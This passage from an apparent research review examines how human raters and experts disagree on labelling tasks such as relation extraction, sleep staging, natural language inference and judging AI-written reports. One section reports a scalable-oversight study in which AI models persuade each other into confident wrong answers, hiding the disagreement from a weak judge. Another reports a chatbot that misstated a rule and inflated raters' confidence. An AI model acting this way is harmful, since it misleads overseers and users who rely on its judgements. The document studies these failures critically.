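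The size of the gain is less clear. The researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so accuracy could have risen partly because workers withdrew from the hardest cases. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) reanalysed the 2018 data for 21 of the relation sentences and found that accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. These figures include some labels that never needed discussion, which dilutes the effect, but they still suggest that discussion helps only modestly.

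People can exchange reasons without a live discussion. In Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues' *MicroTalk* (2016), a worker answers a question, writes a justification, and then sees an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer and may change the answer. The researchers used 20 difficult sentences about whether somebody had lived in a place. Workers who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered.

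More than half of that gain came before anyone saw an opposing argument. Workers who knew they had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that less careful workers had dropped out. Having to write a reason may make people read more carefully, as asking raters to check their own labels does in research on language inference. Evaluators can therefore settle some disputes that seem to need a discussion by asking raters to look again.

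Drapeau and colleagues also compared the complete system with ordinary voting at the same cost. In this comparison they kept only workers whose justifications used relatively complex language, because these workers were better at judging counterarguments. The system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives better workers more weight. Votes beyond the first three or four workers did not help, because the majority was wrong on some sentences. The 84% figure calls for caution because all 20 sentences expressed the relation, so anything that nudged workers towards "yes" would have raised the score.

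Arguments can also persuade people of wrong answers. In an early version of *MicroTalk*, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from the right answer as good ones moved towards it. When the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, workers switched 46% of the time instead of 20%, but their switches were no more likely to be to the correct answer.

The 2025 experiment in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* replaced the other people with a chatbot. Each of 133 people labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 tasks, discussed their reasoning with a language model instructed to ask questions and stay neutral, and then labelled both again. Accuracy on the 21 sentences with usable official answers rose from 53.5% (38 of 71 labels) before the chat to 64.8% (46 of 71) after it.

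The whole gain came from sentences that did not express the relation. Correct labels on those sentences rose from 20 to 29 out of 45, while on the other sentences they fell from 18 to 17 out of 26. The paper reports that the chatbot sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, and that some of them changed their labels as a result. A chatbot with that bias would raise accuracy on this set of sentences even if its questions taught people nothing. No comparison group relabelled the sentences without the chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

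The share of labels that people marked "very sure" also rose from 58% to 85% across both tasks, including the sarcasm task, where there may be no right answer. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the person's label. Rising confidence was therefore a poor sign that a dispute was moving towards the truth.

### Specialists who compare what they see

Discussion should work best when one person has noticed something that the others can check. Eye specialists who look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, have to spot tiny swellings and bleeds in photographs of the retina. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of settling their disagreements. According to the summary in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* (Schaekermann, Law and colleagues), specialists found substantially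 more of the disease by discussing the images in person than by majority vote. A specialist who is the only one to notice a bleed can point it out in a discussion instead of being outvoted.

Discussion takes specialists' time, so researchers often limit it. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland graded 670 eyes and were unanimous on 385. Only the 28 eyes that received three different grades went to adjudication. On the other 257, two specialists outvoted the third. Disagreement was concentrated among the sicker patients. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, the specialists had agreed on the severity in only two. If majority votes missed disease in this study as they did for Krause and colleagues, those 257 eyes were the ones most worth discussing.

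Sleep medicine is a harder test, because the disputes are often about where to draw the line between categories. Technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assign each to one of five stages. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 technologists do this in panels of three. The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). The members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online, without knowing who the others were. For each label, they had to cite a rule from the professional guidelines and say how far the recording met it.

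After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained. Windows in which the signal kept changing were more likely to stay in dispute, as would be expected if the patient was passing from one stage to another and the form allowed only one answer. Disputes were easier to resolve when the technologists had originally viewed different signals, perhaps because one of them had seen evidence that was not on the others' screens.

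The best predictor of a lasting dispute was that only some members had cited a particular feature, above all the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of a dispute matters more than the experts' backgrounds. That is plausible, but the result partly follows from the rules, which link features to stages. Two experts who still prefer different stages will therefore usually cite different features.

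Discussion also changed the share of the night that panels classed as REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosing some brain diseases. The share fell significantly, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The technologists trusted the new results more, but there is no independent way to establish the true sleep stage, so nobody can check whether those results are more accurate.

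### Agreement on a question without an answer

Agreement is evidence that an item has an answer only if groups agree less often on items without one. Two experts who guess independently between two labels will agree on half of the items without an answer. If discussion raises that rate to 80%, and groups agree on 90% of the items with an answer, then agreement raises the chance that a contested item has an answer only from 60% to 63%.

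Groups that meet in person may agree readily. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, three sleep technologists met to discuss 30 disputed windows. They could declare a window irresolvable and had no time limit, yet they reached unanimous decisions on all 30. The anonymous online panels resolved only 63% of their disputes. The gap is large, but the cases and the people differed, so it can't be attributed to social pressure alone.

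One of the three technologists seems to have often given way to the other two. Schaekermann and colleagues report that this person's original labels agreed with the group's final decisions no better than chance (a kappa of 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. Over all 1,920 windows in the dataset, the same technologist had matched the majority about as well as the others had, so general incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The technologist may have been wrong about these particular windows, or may have been less forceful. Schaekermann and colleagues hid everyone's identity in their online system because they had noticed, while designing it, that experts in face-to-face sessions sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert.

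The 2018 experiment with crowd workers tested for conformity. In groups that began two against one, the initial majority's label won about half the time, and Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink. The test is weak, because the other half includes groups that failed to agree as well as groups that the dissenter won over. If dissenters almost never won, some of the majority's wins could still have come from pressure. The payment scheme also gave a lone dissenter a reason to give in. It promised workers an extra 50 cents if everyone in the group chose the correct answer, so a dissenter could earn the bonus only by switching or by persuading both of the others.

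Groups in which one member wrote much more than another were more likely to agree, and their agreement was more likely to be correct. Perhaps the person with the best argument had more to write. These workers used text chat under random pseudonyms, so the member who wrote more could not rely on rank or reputation. Unequal participation would be more worrying in a hospital meeting where the senior doctor does most of the talking.

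Even a group free of social pressure can share a mistake. In 50.5% of all labels on the 21 relation sentences from 2018, raters said that a sentence expressed the relation when the official answer was that it didn't. Discussion reduced that share only to 49.6%. When most people in a group misread a rule in the same way, there may be nobody present to correct them.

Researchers can measure how often this happens by having AI models hold hundreds of discussions on questions with known answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to help a weak judge supervise stronger models. They chose 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In a standard debate, each model defends its original answer for five turns and the judge then decides. In the new method, each model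 looks for the "crux", the premise or step on which the two arguments differ. It then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The discussion stops when the models agree or after five turns.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
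| Always trusting the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

The method clearly beats debate, especially with the weakest judges. But the last row, which is based on the models' own accuracy on the same questions, shows that trusting the better model would have worked slightly better on average. Still, an evaluator doesn't always know which model is better, and the discussion beat the stronger model in one of the two pairs.

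The models agreed in at least 96% of discussions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy figures imply that more than a third of the discussions ended with both models endorsing the wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap". On the hardest questions, judges reached the right answer only 38% of the time after reading one pair's discussions, compared with 57% after reading the same models' independent arguments. One model had persuaded the other to abandon the right answer, so the judge no longer saw a disagreement that might have made it suspicious.

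The models' calibration scores imply that they usually reported high confidence whether their answer was right or wrong, so their confidence didn't reveal which answers were wrong. All four models were well behind the best available systems by the time the paper appeared, so newer ones may make the same mistake less often. Every question also had a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would agree just as readily on questions that have none.

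A partial safeguard is to give the same item to several groups that have no contact with each other. Schaekermann and colleagues assigned up to 16 groups to each of their most contested texts. If half the groups settle on "sarcastic" and half on "not sarcastic", every group has resolved its dispute, but the text is as contested as before. Separate groups can still share a mistake if they all come from the same crowd.

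### An answer that the group can't find

Failure to agree is also weaker evidence than it seems that a disagreement can't be resolved. In the 2018 experiment, workers changed 3.0% of the sarcasm labels and 3.2% of the relation labels to "irresolvable". The relation task had official rules and, for most of its sentences, an official answer. If "irresolvable" labels indicated that no answer existed, they should have been much rarer in the relation task.

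Sometimes the group has the evidence but hasn't looked at it in the right way. During the face-to-face sleep sessions, adjusting how the signals appeared on the screen sometimes ended a dispute without further argument. Three experts who didn't think to change the scale might have recorded such a window as a lasting disagreement. In a few other cases, settling one window also settled the next ones, because the evidence for a stage may appear only when the patient enters it.

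In other cases the missing knowledge has to come from outside the group. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) gave ten non-specialist eye care professionals feedback on their errors in difficult cases. Those who also saw the discussions in which specialists had settled the cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better than those who saw only their errors. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people can learn something from specialists' reasons that they don't learn from a corrected label. If ten lay raters can't agree about the ibuprofen answer, a doctor's explanation is therefore a better test of whether the disagreement can be resolved than more discussion among themselves.

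Researchers should record when even specialists can't agree. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, three anonymous readers exchange comments on an image for a limited number of rounds, and a majority vote settles any remaining dispute. This gives every image a label, which is convenient for testing an AI system. But unless the researchers also keep the final votes, later users of the labels can't tell whether all three readers came to accept a finding or one still rejected it at the end.

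## Disagreement about what a sentence implies

A rater who checks an AI summary has to decide whether each claim in it follows from the source document. Researchers study a small version of this task, natural language inference (NLI). The rater reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assumes the premise is true. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Raters still disagree, even though the two sentences contain most of what they need.

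On one pair, 100 crowd workers split almost evenly among the three labels. In the premise, a park "was given Corbett's name after India became independent", and the hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) traces the split to the words "used to" and to the time the reader has in mind. The workers gave no reasons, so the readings in the table are reconstructed from that analysis.

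| Label | Votes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 36 | "Used to" only means that the park had the name at some time, and it did |
| Neutral | 34 | "Used to" means that the park has since lost the name, and the premise leaves that open |
| Contradiction | 30 | "Used to" means that the park has since lost the name, but the premise suggests that it still has it |

A historian could find out what the park is called today, but that wouldn't settle the label, which depends on what follows from the premise.

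### Asking more people

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such splits are just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

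If a pair has one right answer and raters miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should form a single peak, like repeated measurements of the same table. If raters fall into two camps, their ratings should form two peaks. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one a single bell curve and the other able to combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings set aside. If the extra peaks had been accidents of the ratings used for fitting, they should have made the predictions worse.

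For most pairs the two models did equally well, so one peak was enough. Where they differed, the model with several peaks nearly always did better. Disagreements also persisted when raters saw more or less context.

Even if a model with several peaks fits the ratings better than a single bell curve, the sentence may still have only one reading. If most ratings pile up at one end of the slider and a few trail off towards the middle, a single bell curve will fit badly even if everyone understood the pair in the same way.

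The ten ratings set aside also came from the same crowd, so Young's point about data from a single source applies. If half the crowd shared a misconception, new raters would reproduce both peaks, even though an expert could settle the question. Careless mistakes can also recur if hurried readers tend to make the same ones, and these workers had reason to hurry because they earned only 1.5 cents a pair.

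The votes on the Corbett pair come from ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels per item. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) describes the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI's two main parts. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, so the dataset can't show how often people disagree about ordinary sentences.

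With 100 votes, each label's share is accurate to within about ten percentage points, so it is very unlikely that a large majority of this crowd would agree on one label for the Corbett pair. But more votes sometimes remove an apparent split. In another pair, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The first five raters split three to two between entailment and neutral, but 97 of the 100 later workers chose entailment.

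A small panel can also miss disagreement. Jiang and colleagues, whose workers explained their labels in writing, included 12 pairs on which all five original raters had agreed. The original label remained the most popular for all 12, but workers also chose others. One premise mentions wax models on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original raters had chosen neutral. In the new round, entailment received 23% of the weight, and one worker argued that museums generally attract many people.

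### Reasons for the different labels

Jiang and de Marneffe identified ten possible reasons for disagreement and grouped them under Aroyo and Welty's three sources. The table shows how often they assigned each reason across 450 pairs from ChaosNLI. Some pairs had more than one reason.

| Source | Reasons and number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The sentences | A likely but unstated conclusion (165), a vague or ambiguous word (124), something suggested but not stated (24), garbled text (22), something taken for granted (12) |
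| The instructions | Unclear whether two phrases refer to the same thing (75), a hypothesis that is a question (15), unclear what time the hypothesis refers to (12) |
| The raters | Overlooking or accepting a small addition (51), relying on words that the two sentences share (8) |

In a typical example of an unstated conclusion, somebody calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. He probably agrees, but the text doesn't say so. Raters disagreed over the word "many" in a pair about a venue, probably a stadium, that once squeezed in about 40,000 people. The hypothesis is that it doesn't hold many people. Three of five raters chose entailment, presumably because the speaker complains that the place is too small. The other two chose contradiction, since 40,000 is a lot of people.

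Two people with graduate training in linguistics independently assigned reasons why other people might disagree about each of 110 pairs. Their agreement was fairly good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69), but they weren't choosing the right label.

The linguists' reasons also differed from those the raters gave. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) analysed 1,415 explanations that crowd workers wrote for their own labels. One of the researchers sorted the explanations into a slightly revised version of the same categories, and this classification agreed only weakly with the linguists' earlier analysis of the pairs (alpha = 0.30).

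In 28 of the 122 pairs, workers seemed to be answering different questions. In one pair, the hypothesis is that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some workers judged whether the following was large, while others accepted that it was and judged whether his stance was the reason.

Workers also chose the same label for clearly different reasons in about 13% of the pairs. In one pair, a speaker complains of being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One worker chose contradiction because the speaker had named a different season. Another chose it because somebody who hates the dead plants of winter probably loves summer. The first worker was comparing words and the second was guessing at the speaker's tastes, so they might disagree if the sentence changed slightly.

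Only six responses, on three pairs, showed that a worker had misread the sentences. This suggests that misreading caused little of the disagreement here, although having to explain every label may have made these workers unusually careful.

Raters might also make logical errors, which a linguist could correct. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply "No animals bark". Words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" change which substitutions are valid. If these words confuse people, raters should disagree more about sentence pairs that contain them.

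Choi tested this on the 3,113 pairs in ChaosNLI, using a program that looked for such words. Raters disagreed slightly more about hypotheses that contained them, but the size of the difference was sensitive to the program's mistakes. The program's four categories explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement, and a model with 20 features explained 5%. Given one pair with above-median disagreement and one without, the features could be used to pick out the more contested pair about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

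Difficulty with these words probably isn't a major cause of the splits between raters. But the program didn't analyze how the words combine in a sentence, and one that did might show a stronger effect. The evidence also comes only from pairs that had already divided raters, so there was less variation to explain.

### Labels that their authors withdraw

When raters choose different labels, some of the labels may be mistakes that the raters would admit if they looked again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find these mistakes. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the paper's authors. They labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI, could choose more than one label for a pair, and wrote a sentence to justify each choice.

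At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it for that pair approved their own explanation. If at least one did, they count the label as human label variation, meaning a difference that remains defensible after checking.

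In one pair, for example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. In the first round, two annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The annotator who chose contradiction wrote that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but "as low as" gives only the bottom of the range. In the second round, the annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction both rejected their own explanations, and all four accepted the explanations for neutral, which left neutral as the only label.

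The table shows the results for the whole set. An explanation passes the peer check if at least two of the other three annotators approve it.

| | Explanations | Different labels across the 500 pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Approved by their own authors | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Approved by peers | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

By the annotators' own judgment, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. This higher number must include pairs in which an annotator rejected one explanation but the label remained valid because another explanation supported it.

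Much of the disagreement remained. With 749 labels left for 500 pairs and at most three labels per pair, at least 125 pairs still had more than one label defended by the annotators who gave them. The peer check left at least 71 such pairs. The alpha of 0.69 overstates how much the annotators came to agree, because deleting labels that peers reject tends to raise it even if nobody changes their mind.

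The two checks can also conflict. Two of the other annotators accepted the mistaken explanation about the $5 price, so the peer check would have kept a label that the annotator who gave it had withdrawn.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whose judgments best identified the errors. They ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors among the top 100. A random ranking would put about 15 there. Ranking by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen each label put 35 there, while ranking by how many of the four annotators had chosen it in the first round put 42. Ranking by the annotators' judgments of one another's explanations put 47.

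A few trained people were therefore more useful than a large crowd, although the comparison is biased in their favour because the same four people also decided what counted as an error.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that whether annotators rejected their own explanations depended much more on the annotator than on the pair. By their estimates, an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical than average would reject about 21% of their own explanations, and one equally far below average about 2%. An equal difference in the pairs' difficulty changes the rate only from about 7% to 8%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but the count of 129 errors would probably change with a different four.

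Chew and colleagues also found that some annotators accepted explanations from particular fellow annotators more readily than their general strictness would predict. They take this as evidence that the annotators had stable interpretations. But they warn that the same pattern could appear if specialists agreed with specialists and novices with novices. In that case, the disagreement would reflect unequal knowledge, and experts might be able to resolve some of it.

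### A photograph in place of a caption

More information might settle what a sentence leaves open. In their experiment on everyday scenes, Riedler and colleagues asked the same five people to judge each hypothesis twice, first against a photograph's caption and later against the photograph.

Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 pairs and rose for 85. Average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54 bits, out of a possible 1.52 for five votes and three labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another 27 pairs, the votes were unanimous both times but for different labels, so the photograph changed the answer without affecting agreement.

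A photograph can resolve some raters' uncertainty while creating disagreement among them. Given only the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five people were neutral about whether a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. The person who chose entailment saw a man hunting, while those who chose contradiction saw a man who was shooting and therefore not posing.

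In another photograph, two black dogs snarl at each other, and the hypothesis describes them as pitbulls. Some people accepted this, some denied it and some said they couldn't tell. A dog breeder might be able to settle the disagreement, so expertise can matter even for an everyday scene.

Riedler and colleagues selected pairs that had originally been neutral, aiming for ones where many photographs would change the answer. The balance of rises and falls could differ for other pairs.

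### Would linguists agree?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked whether people draw inferences in the same way when "left to their own devices", and deliberately kept the instructions light. Their experiment is good evidence that people sometimes don't. It can't show whether trained judges with a stricter definition would disagree too, although the word "inherent" in the paper's title suggests disagreement that nobody could remove.

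What a sentence implies depends a great deal on the definition of entailment. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski explain that NLI researchers have generally used a looser definition by Dagan and colleagues (2006), under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Zaenen and colleagues (2005) wanted a more precise definition. Manning (2006) replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because the aim is to model the inferences they make in practice.

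The logical definition would probably settle many of the disputes that Jiang and de Marneffe classified. Sir James could nod without agreeing, so that label would be neutral. The same reasoning applies to conclusions that are merely likely or suggested, small additions, and hypotheses that only share words with the premise. Together these account for 248 of the 508 reasons in the table, about half. Another fifth concern the instructions and would need further rules, for example on whether two phrases refer to the same person. The definition wouldn't settle the rest, which mostly involve vague words, such as whether 40,000 is "many".

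For the Corbett pair, the logical definition of entailment rules out contradiction, because the premise allows for the park to have lost the name later. But linguists who accept that definition could still disagree about whether "no longer" is part of what "used to" means or only something it suggests. The label is neutral if it is part of the meaning and entailment if it is only suggested.

The closest experimental evidence is mixed. The annotators for *VariErr NLI* had training in computational linguistics, but their initial alpha was only 0.35, on pairs chosen because people had already disagreed about them. The raters in Riedler and colleagues' experiment were told to choose entailment only if the hypothesis was "definitely true", but they were unanimous on fewer than half of the captions. They were mostly computer science students, and most weren't native speakers of English, although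 they reported reading it very well.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) cites some evidence of higher agreement. Bayer and colleagues (2005) relabelled an early NLI collection, and their judges agreed on 91% of the examples after the researchers had filtered out the problematic ones. But the filtering probably removed many of the pairs that would have tested a strict definition hardest. Strict wording and some training evidently don't guarantee agreement, and these results leave open how far linguists applying the logical definition would agree on contested pairs.

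Jayaweera and Dorr separate ambiguity in the text from gaps in the instructions, and say that clearer instructions can usually fix only the gaps. They class likely but unstated conclusions as ambiguity in the text. But an instruction to accept only what must be true would settle the label for Sir James's nod, even though his opinion would remain unknown. The line between an ambiguous text and an unclear instruction therefore depends partly on how entailment is defined. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method exists for telling the two apart.

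If linguists did agree under a strict definition, it would be mostly because they shared a convention, not because they had discovered something. A lay rater who thinks Sir James probably agrees and a linguist who says his agreement doesn't logically follow can both be right, because they are answering different questions. The linguist has no fact about Sir James that the lay rater missed. Somebody who misreads "as low as" has made a real mistake, but any careful reader can correct it.

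The hypothesis adds the words "said the report", but the premise mentions no report. The label is therefore neutral under the logical definition, and a linguist would overrule 97 of the 100 crowd workers. Some of the 97 may not have noticed the addition and would change their label once somebody pointed it out. Others may have noticed it and thought it too minor to matter.

Which definition to use depends on the evaluator's purpose. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that an AI summary would be inaccurate if it added "said the report" when the source mentions no report. An evaluator looking for invented details should therefore use the strict definition and can train people to apply it. An evaluator who wants to know what readers will take a chatbot's answer to mean needs those readers' own interpretations, and a linguist's judgment can't replace them when they disagree.

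## How far experts agree on long AI-written answers

An expert judging a long AI answer has to consider dozens of questions, rather than the single question involved in judging a pair of sentences. The answer can be accurate and easy to read but also incomplete and badly sourced, so an expert who has to give a single verdict must decide how much each of these matters.

Suppose two AI systems write reports on whether to install a heat pump in an old house. A heating engineer and an energy adviser score both reports out of ten, and their scores match. But the engineer cares most about accuracy and sources, while the adviser cares most about whether the report covers everything the homeowner needs to know.

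| Quality | Report A | Report B | Engineer's weight | Adviser's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 | 40% | 30% |
| Completeness | 5 | 9 | 20% | 40% |
| Clarity | 6 | 8 | 10% | 20% |
| Citations | 9 | 5 | 30% | 10% |

The engineer's weighted average is 7.9 for report A and 6.9 for report B, while the adviser's is 6.8 for A and 7.8 for B, so they prefer different reports even though they agree about everything in both. An evaluator who records only their preferences sees that the experts disagree, and asking a third expert would only add another set of weights.

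### Choosing the better answer

Early evaluations of long answers mostly relied on crowd workers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired one to three experts in each of seven fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. GPT-3 wrote one of the answers in 75 of the pairs, and people wrote both answers in the rest.

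Only four fields had more than one expert. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Each figure is based on 20 pairs, so the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of the experts' written reasons with 50 from crowd workers on an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' judgments and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers more often chose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

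The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. The counts of deciding factors are less affected by that problem, but they are small.

Experts may prefer different answers because they weigh the same qualities differently. One expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head. The first gave a hormonal and an environmental cause, and the second said that the matter seemed unsettled and offered one theory. The expert chose the first because it covered more causes, but another expert might have preferred the second for admitting doubt. Xu and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is not a failure by either expert.

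In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to rank full research reports on computer science questions. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six AI systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 rankings give 600 pairwise comparisons, and two experts made each comparison.

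The two experts gave the same verdict (one report better, the other better, or a tie) on 55.0% of the pairs. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when only one expert declared a tie. That can't be right as described, because half credit for every remaining pair would raise the total to only 77.5%. Full credit would explain the figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs and that only one of them declared a tie in another 28%. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether a small difference was enough to pick a winner.

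The largest set of comparisons comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Random choices would give 50% and 25%.

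Experts agreed more on law and regulation (Fleiss' kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348), though even in law they were far from unanimous. Lv and colleagues suggest that claims about law are easier to verify. This is plausible, but the reports on law may also have differed more in quality.

### Near-experts, deep experts and a model judge

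If disagreement came mostly from a lack of knowledge, experts who know the topic better should agree more with one another. Hwang and colleagues tested the related question of whether experts agree more with an LLM judge when they know the topic better.

In the near-expert setting, four of the five experts each chose five existing questions in or near their own area. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately and ranked the reports on those questions. They also marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated completeness and checked whether citations supported the claims. The table shows how often an expert and the model judge gave the same result for a pair of reports.

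| What the expert judged | Near-experts (60 pairs) | Deep experts (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the separate scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Completeness | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Deeper expertise therefore didn't bring the experts closer to the judge overall, although agreement on relevance rose. With so few pairs, shifts of 8 to 11 percentage points could be due to chance. The questions also differed between the two settings, as did one of the six AI systems. Each deep expert had also written the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the science from that of knowing exactly what the asker wanted.

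A follow-up gives clearer evidence of a difference between near-experts and deep experts. Experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement subjective. In both settings they kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective.

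Perhaps deep experts know enough to see that both views are defensible. They may also have been reluctant to concede a point about their own question to a machine, and choosing "subjective" let them avoid doing so. Testing these explanations would require showing the same passages to a second deep expert. In both settings only one expert judged each question, so the results compare experts with a model and can't show whether deep experts would agree with each other. The panel had five people, so one stubborn or unusually generous expert could change the overall result.

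### Splitting an answer into parts

Experts who differ only in how they weigh an answer's qualities should agree more when asked about one quality at a time. They often do, but how much more they agree depends on how narrow the question is.

Some of the highest agreement comes from checking citations. For *DEER* (2025), two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience in the subject checked 100 claims from AI reports against the sources cited and reached a kappa of 0.80. They only had to decide whether the cited source supported the claim, not whether the claim was true.

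Checking facts against a wider body of evidence is harder. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors compared single facts in AI-written conclusions with a long medical review, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.52. Agreement rose between rounds, after they discussed their disagreements.

Agreement was lower still when fact-checkers had the whole web to search. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write standards for AI answers about the news, and other specialists applied them independently.

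| Question for the specialists | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| Is the source a state-controlled outlet? | 0.69 |
| If the answer isn't neutral, which way does it lean? | 0.65 |
| Does the evidence support this factual claim? | 0.39 |

Surprisingly, experts agreed least on facts and among the most on political neutrality. This is probably because the specialists judged neutrality with a flowchart that had separate rules for different kinds of question, while the fact-checkers had one general rule, which was to call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it. The fact-checkers' written reasons showed that most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply this rule. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy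 problem. Two experts could know of the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most states".

When experts agree on neutrality, they are agreeing on a convention. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and a different company's flowchart might produce equally high agreement on different verdicts. For source type, revising the guidelines raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on the items used to develop the guidelines.

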